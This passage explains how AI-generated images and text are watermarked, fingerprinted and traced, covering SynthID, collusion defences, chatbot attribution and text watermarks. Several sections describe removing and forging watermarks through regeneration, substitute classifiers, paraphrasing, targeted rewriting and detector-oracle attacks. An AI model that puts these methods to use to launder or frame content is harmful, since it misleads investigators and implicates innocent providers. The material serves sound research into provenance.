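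An investigator could use this to decide whether a social media account posts pictures from a service that watermarks its images, but it would be almost no help in a case about one warehouse picture.

### Do any of these schemes use a map of the units?

None of the schemes described so far requires knowing what individual units do. Those that change weights or latents train against an extractor, and the gradient of the extractor's error already shows which direction to change each weight. Noise-based schemes treat the denoising network as a single reversible process, and Yossef and colleagues' method doesn't require the weights at all. A scheme that uses a map of units like Bau and colleagues' may exist, but designers who can train against an extractor have little reason to build one.

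### False matches when tracing users

Suppose North uses a 48-bit mark and requires at least 41 matching bits. If the bits read from an unrelated picture behave like fair coin flips, the chance that k of them match a given customer's string is C(48, k)/2⁴⁸, where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 48. The chance of at least 41 matches is

P = Σ C(48, k)/2⁴⁸, for k = 41, …, 48
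= 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

or about 3 in 10 million. That is reassuring if North already suspects someone and compares the picture with one string only. Fei and colleagues call this claim-based verification. But if North has no suspect, it has to search all its customers' strings. With 100,000 independent strings, the chance that an unrelated picture matches at least one of them is

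1 − (1 − 3.1 × 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ 3.1%

With a million customers it would be about 27%.

North can raise the threshold, but edits to a picture flip some bits of genuine marks. The table shows what happens if each bit of a genuine mark has an independent 10% chance of being misread.

| Message length and threshold | Chance of matching one given string | Chance of matching any of 100,000 | Genuine marks found |
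|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, at least 41 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1% | 90% |
| 48 bits, at least 46 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00004% | 13% |
| 96 bits, at least 81 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00002% | 97% |

If North requires 46 matching bits, it will very rarely accuse anyone falsely, but it will miss most of the pictures its customers made. Doubling the message length solves both problems, because the share of matching bits varies less in a longer message. An unrelated picture will rarely match on much more than 50% of the bits, and a customer's picture will rarely match on much less than 90%.

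The last row assumes that a 96-bit mark is as easy to read as a 48-bit one, which is optimistic. Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off among the message's length, robustness and visibility. If North keeps the mark equally faint, a longer message will have more errors. A provider can use the extra bits better by giving customers strings that differ in as many places as possible or by adding an error-correcting code. The version of SynthID for partner companies can hold a 136-bit message. Numbering 100,000 customers takes 17 of those bits, which leaves 119 for redundancy.

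Gowal and colleagues note that the coin-flip assumption usually doesn't hold for bits read from unmarked pictures. An extractor may, for example, return a 1 in the third position for most photographs. If North draws its customers' strings at random, this doesn't change the 3.1%, because a random string has the same chance of matching any fixed set of bits. But if the extractor returns nearly the same bits for many unmarked photographs, the false matches will fall repeatedly on any customer whose string resembles those bits. A second false match against the same person would then look like confirmation, even though it has the same cause as the first.

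North can check for this by running the extractor on a large collection of unmarked pictures. SynthID makes its basic decision, whether a mark is present at all, in a similar way. If the detector gives a picture the score s, and the n unmarked pictures in the collection have scores s₁, …, s_n, it calculates

ρ = (1 + number of s_i that are at least s) / (n + 1)

and reports a mark only if ρ is below a chosen limit, which is then also a limit on the false positive rate. This requires no assumption about coin flips, as long as the collection resembles the pictures that people will submit. But ρ can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To confirm a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻¹² in this way, North would need about 240 billion unmarked pictures. Measurement can therefore support a claim that a picture is marked, while the tiny error rates that providers calculate for naming a customer always rest partly on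 assumptions.

### Customers who combine their copies

Two customers who each have a copy of the model may cooperate to escape tracing, most simply by averaging the weights of their copies. Fei and colleagues report that with earlier schemes the merged model still makes good pictures, but the watermark string in them matches neither customer well and could even point to someone who wasn't involved.

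The colluders escape because their merged model produces too few matching bits. Two random 48-bit strings agree in about 24 positions. If the merged model keeps those 24 bits and produces the other 24 at random, about 12 of the random bits will match the first customer's string. That gives 36 matches on average, short of the 41 that North requires.

Film and music companies have dealt with collusion by designing strings so that any mixture of them still identifies at least one of the people who made the mixture. Fei and colleagues doubt that watermarks in generators can hold enough bits for such strings, and note that the strings help only after the merged model is in use. Their own method makes merged copies useless.

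It takes advantage of the fact that a network's units have no fixed order or scale. Consider a small part of a network in which two units calculate 2x and 5x, and the next layer combines them with weights 3 and 1:

3 × 2x + 1 × 5x = 11x

A second customer's copy can have the two units in the opposite order, with the weights swapped to match, and still produce 11x. But if the customers average their copies, both units calculate 3.5x and both weights are 2, so the result is 14x. If the second copy instead has its signs flipped, so that it calculates −2x and −5x with weights −3 and −1, it also produces 11x, but averaging the copies makes every number zero.

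Fei and colleagues apply different reorderings, rescalings and sign flips to the extra module in each customer's decoder, without changing how any copy works. When they merged two copies of Stable Diffusion 2 and generated pictures for captions from the COCO dataset, the FID rose from 23 to 79, which makes the merged model practically useless.

The defence works because the colluders don't know which unit in one copy corresponds to which unit in the other. If they could match the units, even without knowing what the units do, they could undo the reordering before averaging. The company also can't use the defence to identify who tried to collude.

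Customers of a hosted service don't have the model's weights to merge, but they can compare pictures. Gowal and colleagues recommend that the same prompt and seed always produce the same marked picture, because otherwise someone could generate a picture repeatedly and study how the marks differ. A provider that marks each customer's pictures with a different string can't follow this advice across accounts, because two customers who use the same prompt and seed would receive pictures that differ mainly in the mark.

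### How SynthID works

Google DeepMind introduced SynthID for images in August 2023. Gowal and colleagues describe it as a pair of neural networks, an encoder f that adds the mark to a finished picture and a decoder g that looks for it. (Neither is part of the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model.) Training solves

minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where x is a picture, τ is a random edit and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missing the mark in an edited picture, and the second penalises finding a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps the perceptual distance d between the marked and original pictures below a limit. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, the scheme can't depend on the units of any generator.

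The researchers test the system against 30 kinds of everyday edits, such as rotation, cropping, compression, photo filters and added text. They judge invisibility mainly by asking people. In internal tests, team members compare the marked and unmarked versions side by side and try to pick the marked one. The team aims for them to be right 40% to 60% of the time. Nearly uniform pictures are difficult, and the system can leave them unmarked.

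SynthID detects its mark separately from reading the message the mark carries, so a picture can count as marked even if editing has destroyed the message. Gowal and colleagues call this message the payload, and it can distinguish between models, partner companies or users. They also considered storing a compact description of every generated picture and requiring a questioned picture to match one of these descriptions as well as carry the right payload. This would make it harder to falsely attribute a picture to a provider by copying that provider's mark onto it. The drawbacks are the cost of storage and an increase in chance matches as the database grows.

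Google can update the decoder at any time, but a released encoder is hard to replace. Pictures it has marked stay in circulation for years, so every later detector has to recognise the old mark, even if that mark has weaknesses.

The published accuracy figures are for SynthID-O, the version for partner companies. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the paper's results that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked pictures under the harshest version of each edit, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. With several strong edits combined, the figures were 98.06% and 55.96%. Google DeepMind ran these tests itself, and they cover everyday edits but not deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark.

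### Who uses it, and who can check

The public detector can recognise marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page. In May 2026, Google put the total marked with SynthID at over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (InfoQ, 2026). In October, it gave a figure of more than 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

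Until recently, outsiders had only limited ways to check for the mark. Google's Gemini app recognised marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website recognised marks from OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). A detector that covered several companies was open only to selected testers. Google opened it to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced on the 7th in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. According to Kitson (2026, *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*), the checks built into Google Search, Gemini and Chrome already handle more than a million requests a day.

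Google's SynthID Detector accepts images, video and audio, and reports whether it found a watermark. Its terms of use set daily limits and ban automated bulk checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Such limits make it harder for an attacker to test one altered picture after another. The site deletes each upload after the check but keeps a short signature of the file for 24 hours.

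The site's guidance describes false alarms as very rare but possible, and gives no rate. At the 0.1% rate used in the published tests, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

If North were a SynthID partner, the newspaper could upload the warehouse picture and get strong evidence that a participating company's AI had made or edited it. The picture could still be a real photograph with a minor edit, since participating tools also mark photographs they edit. The result wouldn't include the customer's name or account, and only a company able to read the watermark's payload could check whether it contained either. If the detector found nothing, the newspaper would learn little about the picture's origin.

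## Removing and forging watermarks

Google DeepMind's published accuracy figures for SynthID cover everyday edits such as cropping and compression. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, distinguishes robustness to ordinary sharing from security against someone trying to defeat the mark. Whoever faked the warehouse picture may want to remove North's mark, while someone embarrassed by a real photograph of a fire may want to add it so that the photograph looks generated.

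### What theory rules out

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as those that keep a picture close to the original. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker.

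The attacker must be able to score the quality of an output as a number Q(x, y) between 0 and 1, which measures how well the output y answers the prompt x. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A long series of these changes must be able to turn any good output into any other.

The proof starts from the false positive rate, ε. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked outputs, so under any one secret key only a small share of the good answers to a prompt can count as marked. If a million different pictures would serve equally well as "a burning warehouse" and ε is 0.1%, about 1,000 of them count as marked. The attacker starts at one of these and wanders at random among the good pictures, rejecting any change that lowers the quality. After enough steps, the picture y′ no longer depends on the starting point or the key,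 so approximately

P(detector flags y′) ≤ ε, with Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which scheme the provider uses.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging whether an output is good is usually no harder than producing a good one. In 2023, they could use language models to rate text but not pictures, and they expected that to change. Vision-language models that can assess pictures are now common. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that watermarking also requires many good outputs to choose from. If a prompt has only one right answer, the attacker has no other good output to switch to, but the provider can't embed a watermark either.

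The theorem allows the attacker to end up with a different picture. This doesn't matter to someone who wants any convincing image of a burning warehouse, but someone who wants to pass off a particular generated artwork as their own must keep it recognisable, and the theorem doesn't cover attacks with that constraint. It also assumes that the attack takes a manageable number of steps, without establishing this for any real image generator. The theorem covers only removal, so it leaves open whether a provider can prevent forgery.

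A second theorem does apply to attackers who want to keep the picture, but only for faint marks. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, analysed regeneration, a class of attack that adds random noise to a picture and has a generative model reconstruct it. Let e₀ be the share of marked pictures that the detector misses after the attack, and e₁ the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly flags after the same treatment. They proved that for any detector

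e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf(d / (2√2)), where d = √ᾱ · W / √(1 − ᾱ)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked pictures, the smallest average distance that the pictures in one collection would have to move to match the other collection. ᾱ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the attacker adds more noise, and erf is the Gauss error function. The ratio d compares the size of the mark's effect with the size of the noise. When d is small, the noise makes marked and unmarked pictures almost indistinguishable, and the reconstruction can't restore the difference.

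| Effect of the mark relative to the noise (d) | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 5% |

If d is 1 and the detector wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures, it must miss about 62% of marked ones.

A mark such as Tree-Ring changes pictures a great deal, so d is large, the bound is close to zero, and the theorem no longer limits the detector. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the reconstructed picture looks good. More noise strengthens the bound but tends to damage the picture. Saberi and colleagues call e₁ the "spoofing error", but in this theorem it measures accidental false alarms, not deliberate forgery.

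Their experiments fit this division. Regeneration reduced the AUC of several faint marks to below 0.65 with minimal visible change, but hardly affected Tree-Ring. They then attacked Tree-Ring with a substitute classifier, as surrogate attackers do with fingerprints, and its AUC fell to 0.14 after tiny changes to the pixels. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the attacked pictures as less likely to be marked than pictures that had never been marked. StegaStamp, which is designed to survive printing and photographing, failed only when the changes were large enough that people might notice them.

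Saberi and colleagues conclude that designing a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because a watermark could in principle resist every attacker who must keep the picture nearly unchanged and still fail against one who will accept a different picture of equal quality.

### Removal in competitions and benchmarks

In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition in which 298 teams tried to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. According to *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025), the top five teams removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping the visual quality high.

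*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. The organisers told entrants which watermarking methods they had used in the first part of the competition, but told them nothing in the second. After the winning attack, a detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% still found the watermark in 3.7% of the 300 pictures in the first part and 4.3% of the 300 in the second. Keeping the method secret seems to have offered little protection, although the two parts used different pictures and watermarks.

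The loss of quality was moderate. For StegaStamp, the team's basic attack damaged colour and contrast and gave an FID of 85.4. Further processing lowered the FID to 30.8, and the share of pictures in which the detector still found a mark rose only from 2.3% to 3.7%. (FID runs high on small collections, so these two values are comparable only with each other.)

In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. Of these watermarks, 26 are added to finished pictures and six are added during generation. Many modern marks survived compression, blurring and small crops. Rotating the picture by anything other than a right angle defeated many of them, because the detector could no longer line up the pattern. A few schemes can realign the picture, and these did better.

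Regeneration did the most damage. It replaces the pixels that carry the mark, so marks added to finished pictures largely disappeared. Gaussian Shading and another noise-based scheme, MaXsive, held up much better. Regeneration often changes the picture significantly, whereas attacks designed specifically for watermarks disrupted the marks strongly with fairly little loss of quality. Defenders also trade image quality for robustness. StegaStamp was the most robust of the marks added to finished pictures, but it altered them more visibly than most modern alternatives.

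Abud and colleagues calculated their detection thresholds by assuming that the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips. That assumption often fails, so the real false positive rate may differ from their nominal 0.01%. The ranking of attack classes is more trustworthy than any single detection rate.

They also concluded that learned watermarks now outperform classic, hand-designed ones. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), however, found in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* that classic watermarking is more secure than modern methods and similarly robust. They argue that real deployments should prioritize security over extremely low false-alarm rates. The two groups may disagree because they chose different false-alarm rates or tested different classic schemes, so a design's age doesn't reliably indicate how secure it is.

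Adding a second watermark can erase the first. In tests by Abud and colleagues, most schemes without a secret key lost the original message when someone applied the same scheme again. In schemes with a key, the message could survive if the second mark used a different key. Marks made during generation were barely affected by marks added later, except for one scheme that carries only 10 bits. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) contradicts that last finding. In its tests of 48 pairs of schemes, one type of added mark removed marks made during generation. Whoever marks a picture last could then plausibly claim to have made it. This is more serious than a missing mark because the detector returns a confident wrong answer.

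These are mostly research schemes, and providers can keep a commercial system more secret. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test of SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, with the Gemini app as the detector. The mark withstood one attack but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise success rate, but the result agrees with the general weakness of marks on finished pictures. It is also consistent with Gowal and colleagues, who made SynthID robust to weak regeneration models and describe protection against worst-case attacks as largely unsolved.

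### A provider's mark on a real photograph

A negative result from a watermark detector is already weak evidence, and removing watermarks makes it only somewhat weaker. Forging them does more harm because it undermines the positive results that investigators would otherwise rely on.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of North's pictures and 0.1% of real photographs. A positive result is then 950 times as likely for one of North's pictures as for a real photograph. If people forge North's mark onto just 2% of the real photographs that end up in dispute, the ratio falls to about 45. Eliminating every accidental false alarm would raise it only to 47.5.

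In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) use the term "reversal attack" for making authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. If the newspaper's warehouse picture were a real photograph, the warehouse's owner could use a forged mark to dismiss it as generated. A forged mark on an offensive photograph could damage North's reputation. If the mark identified accounts, copying one customer's message could implicate that customer.

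Saberi and colleagues forged watermarks, needing only the ability to have a picture of their choice marked. They made real photographs register as marked, which made every scheme they tested worse at separating marked from unmarked pictures. The most resistant scheme still accepted some forgeries at a strict threshold.

A watermark can resist removal but not forgery, or the reverse. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) reports that Stable Signature resisted forgery but was fragile under removal, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but failed against forgery. Gaussian Shading is therefore a risky basis for accusing anyone, even though it did well against regeneration in the benchmark of Abud and colleagues. In its designers' own tests, the paper's scheme correctly verified ownership 99% of the time under removal attacks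 and 96.3% under forgery.

One defence against forgery is to tie each mark to the content of its picture, so that it doesn't work when copied to another. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID to do this. For noise-based marks, *PGID* (2026) observes that such schemes improve resistance to forgery but the marks can still be removed. These schemes depend on running the generator backwards to recover the noise, and the paper describes recent attacks that exploit this step.

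People can also dispute a positive result when nobody has forged a watermark. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Such cases make it easier for people to reject correct results, as does the possibility of forgery.

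### The problem with a public detector

Attackers can use a public detector to check whether they have succeeded. Young and colleagues call attempts to exploit this feedback "oracle attacks" and recommend that providers add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public.

Gowal and colleagues recommend limiting how often people can query the detector, and Google's public site does so. For images, according to Rijo, the site also reports only whether it detected a watermark. A numerical score would be more useful to an attacker, who could see whether each small change brought them closer to their goal.

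Query limits work best against attacks that need thousands of queries. Saberi and colleagues trained their substitute classifier on collected examples, so they needed no queries to prepare their attack. If an existing attack works 90% of the time, a single query is usually enough to confirm success. In the NeurIPS competition, teams could check their scores only five times a day, and the best teams still removed nearly every watermark.

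The limits also affect honest users, since a newsroom checking a large archive needs many answers, just as an attacker does. Giving trusted investigators wider access would help, but the public still couldn't verify the results themselves. A provider that discovers an attack can at least change the public detector, which is harder with a detector that people have downloaded.

### Open weights and missing marks

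If the weights of generator A are public, a user can avoid watermarking by skipping a separate marking step or, for a noise-based scheme, by starting from ordinary noise. Neither method avoids a watermark trained into the weights, but a user might remove it by modifying the model.

In their 2026 study of customer-specific decoders, Fei and colleagues report that their mark remains readable with high accuracy after changes to the model, including fine-tuning and pruning, even when the generated pictures have become much worse. This helps the provider, because an attacker gains nothing by removing the mark if doing so ruins the model. But robustness to model changes is not enough, because an attacker can instead remove the mark from each finished picture, as Stable Signature's weakness under removal shows.

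Besides fine-tuning or pruning a model, a user can replace its marked decoder with a compatible unmarked one. Extending the mark to the denoising network would make replacement harder.

Publishing the marking tool or the detector creates further risks. Gowal and colleagues expect watermarks to be particularly easy to remove in that case, because attackers can work directly on the detector's network. They consider false positives the more important threat for open systems, and suggest that choosing the hidden message carefully can reduce them. They also warn that releasing one version may help attackers build substitutes for similar private versions.

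### What a removable watermark is still good for

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, and above all impractical on a large scale for people without access to the system's internals. Zhang and colleagues also see uses for weak watermarks, which let developers keep generated pictures out of training data, let services trace exact copies of their output, and make misinformation less convenient to produce.

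This defence is convincing when the goal is to label ordinary content in bulk. Suppose that people try to disguise 1% of generated pictures and succeed 95% of the time, and that the detector finds 99% of the pictures nobody tried to disguise. It then finds about 98% of all generated pictures, which is enough to label a social media feed or filter a training set, but only 5% of those that someone tried to disguise. The newspaper's investigator deals mostly with pictures that someone had a reason to disguise, so a detection rate measured on ordinary content is a poor guide to such cases. In the guidance for its own detector, as Rijo reports it, Google acknowledges that no signal is completely robust and advises people to gather other evidence.

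Making watermarks harder to remove deters casual users, who may not know that a mark exists or may not bother to remove it. Determined attackers can still remove some marks with little effort. Shamshad and colleagues needed less than two hours on a single graphics processor to train their attack on StegaStamp, and if someone packages such an attack, later users don't have to train it themselves. Making removal harder also has limited benefit for a provider because a deceiver can always switch to a generator that adds no mark.

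That ceiling doesn't apply to forgery. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph by adding North's mark has to reproduce that particular mark, and no other generator can supply it. Making forgery harder therefore makes positive results more trustworthy, even if removal stays easy. It makes sense for a provider whose detector may support accusations to put more effort into preventing forgery than into the last few percentage points of resistance to removal.

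## Tracing text to a language model

Any trace of the language model that wrote a paragraph must lie in the choice of words, their order or the formatting. A paragraph may have only 200 words, and readers see all of them, whereas a generator or a watermark can slightly change most of the pixel values in a picture without anyone noticing.

A language model makes these choices one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Different models assign different probabilities, so each may favour certain words often enough to make its text identifiable.

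### Telling chatbots apart by their wording

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots wrote a response: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. Each chatbot gave 11,000 responses to the same set of prompts, with 10,000 used for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

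To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier was given | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1 |
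| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Responses summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 |

Word choice alone provides most of the information needed to tell which model wrote a text. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A simple classifier using only single words and word pairs identified the correct model 85.5% of the time.

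Each classifier tested on paraphrased or translated text had trained on text rewritten in the same way, much as Yu and colleagues retrained theirs on altered images. The results show that rewriting leaves differences between the chatbots, but a classifier trained only on ordinary responses may do much worse on a paraphrase.

The fingerprint also seems to depend more on training data in text than in images, where changing only the random seed gave a GAN its own fingerprint. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma, models from two different companies, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A model can also pick up another model's fingerprint by training on its output. When they fine-tuned two copies of a third model, Qwen, one on Llama's responses and the other on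 Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

### Newer versions and unfamiliar models

Companies replace their language models every few months, so a classifier soon has to work on text from versions it wasn't trained on. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects classifiers for five families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They trained the classifiers to identify only the family, using text from one version of each, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then tested them on three later versions, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

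| Accuracy (%) | Classifier of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.56 | 99.72 |
| New kinds of text | 95.04 | 97.97 |
| Newer versions | 71.98 | 84.30 |
| Newer versions and new kinds of text | 65.27 | 74.27 |

ATLAS, their own method, starts from an open language model and trains a small add-on for each family, so that the model imitates that family's writing. It then checks which imitation best predicts the questioned text. If imitation k gives the next token the probability p_k, the family's score for that token is

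r_k = product over the other families j of min(p_k / p_j, 1)

If three imitations assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to a token, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.125. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens, using several softened versions of the formula, and picks the family with the highest average. No token can contribute more than 1, so a few odd words can't decide the result. Like inversion, the method measures how well each candidate accounts for the output, but it also works for models whose weights are private because it uses imitations.

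These results show that near-perfect accuracy is still possible with recent models, but only until the next release, so an investigator has to keep collecting text from every new version.

Models outside the candidate list cause more serious errors. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training, their classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues ran a version of ATLAS with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates, and it attributed 85.2% of the texts from Kimi K2.6 to Claude and 90.6% of the texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. The test could also return "none", but it did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from the seven recent models they examined. One possible reason for the misattributions is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. The same test identified the correct teacher for all six models known to be distilled. But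 Ko and colleagues don't assume that Kimi or DeepSeek were distilled from the Claude or GPT families, and resemblance alone doesn't establish it.

Even book-length text doesn't solve the open-world problem. For *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models write books averaging 49,000 words. They scored attribution methods by F1, which combines missed and wrong attributions into a number from 0 to 1. With plenty of training books, the best methods reached 0.96 on models they had seen. When the author was a model left out of training, so the right answer was "unknown", the best score was 0.58.

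Attribution also gets harder when a person wrote the first draft. In *Beyond Via* (2026), models from four families polished the abstracts of academic papers, and a classifier picked the right family only about 60% of the time.

An attacker can rewrite a text so that it is attributed to an innocent provider. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers correctly attributed 85.9% of unaltered summaries, but attributed 60.8% of rewritten ones to a wrong model chosen by the attacker.

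### Features inside a model that reads the text

The work on artifact units examined the generator that made the pictures, whereas research on the internal features of text detectors usually examines a different model, which reads the finished text. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) passed human- and machine-written texts through Google's small open model Gemma-2-2b. They used sparse autoencoders to break its activations into features, summed each feature over the whole text, and trained a classifier on the totals to recognise machine-written text.

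The features belong to Gemma, whichever model generated the text. A strong activation on a passage by GPT-4o gives information about the passage and how Gemma represents it, but not about which parts of GPT-4o produced it. The method therefore doesn't need access to the weights of the model that generated the text.

Several useful features responded to traits that people also notice, such as needless complexity, assertive claims, long-winded introductions and repetition. The researchers checked what a feature meant by strengthening it while Gemma generated text and looking at how the writing changed. This is a causal test, like the insertion experiments on GANs, but it shows only how the feature affects Gemma's own writing.

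A few features responded mainly to text from one group of models, such as GPT-3.5 and its successors, and might help with attribution. But the feature for the GPT group was also very sensitive to sentence length. The general features worked less well on essays and reviews, where models imitate people more closely. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that a prompt asking for a more personal style can make detection difficult.

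The feature descriptions may also be wrong. A public database had linked one of the general features to mathematical expressions and another to diabetes. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that Kuznetsov and colleagues did not measure how accurate their descriptions were. Dugan and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then predict from the description alone how strongly the feature would activate on other texts. They kept only features whose predicted activations correlated well with the real ones.

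Their best classifier using readable features had an F1 of 0.92 on a test set unlike its training data, compared with 0.75 for a conventional detector made by fine-tuning Gemma. On familiar data, the conventional detector scored higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.91. Readable features made the detector easier to check and more reliable on unfamiliar text. Both studies focus on distinguishing human from machine writing rather than identifying which model wrote a text.

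### Watermarking with favoured words

A provider can also add a pattern by influencing the random choice of each token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a scheme that uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, again for each token. The program slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many of a text's tokens come from the favoured lists.

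Suppose the favoured list always holds half the vocabulary, and a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 favoured ones. Unmarked text would contain about 100. The z-score measures how unusual the excess is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Here G is the number of favoured tokens, T is the length of the passage and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) still uses this score. With a threshold of 4, the expected false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. The real rate can be higher because the z-score is an approximation, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes.

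A 40-token passage with the same 65% share of favoured tokens would have 26 of them, and z would be only 1.9. The mark is just as strong per token, but the passage is too short to rule out chance.

### SynthID-Text

Raising the probability of some words changes how the model writes. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text, the counterpart of its image watermark, to avoid this. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which chooses each token by a tournament. The program draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them up. A function based on the secret key and the previous four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. The program then pairs the winners again, using a different function in each round, until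 one token is left.

Take a single round in which the model considers "quickly" and "rapidly" equally likely. Half the time, the two draws are different words, and the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four. Otherwise both draws are the same word, and its value is 1 half the time. The average value is

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 0.625

compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. The detector averages these values over every token and round, and a high average indicates the watermark. It needs the key but not the language model. Averaged over all possible keys, each of the two competitors is equally likely to win, so every word keeps its original probability.

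Google tested the system on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. This supports the claim that the watermark doesn't make answers worse, but the test did not measure how well the watermark survives editing.

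### Short, factual and paraphrased text

The tournament has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next word. If one word has a probability of 99%, the two draws differ only 2% of the time, and the average value after one round is 0.505. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example, where only one word can come next. Computer code and proofread text have the same problem because most of their tokens are fixed in advance. Yossef and colleagues explain that no watermark can avoid this limit without changing the model's probabilities, because a prompt with only one possible answer must get that answer with or without a watermark.

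Paraphrasing removes the mark because the detector has to reconstruct the functions from the exact words. Each value depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token can change five values. If someone replaces a random fifth of the tokens, about 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the values stay the same, which may still be enough in a long text. If they replace half, only about 3% do. Anthropic likewise expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the detector may also miss text that is very short, translated or mixed into other writing, but gives no detection rates. Yossef and colleagues argue that a mark in the meaning of a text would be harder to remove, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

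Suppose the picture of the burning warehouse arrived with a 100-word eyewitness account. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, including news media, so the newspaper could apply to use it. It can detect only Claude's watermark, because other providers have their own keys. A positive result would mean that Claude had probably processed the account. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, so the account could still come from a real witness who had asked Claude to translate it. The result wouldn't identify who had used Claude, because the watermark contains no information about the user.

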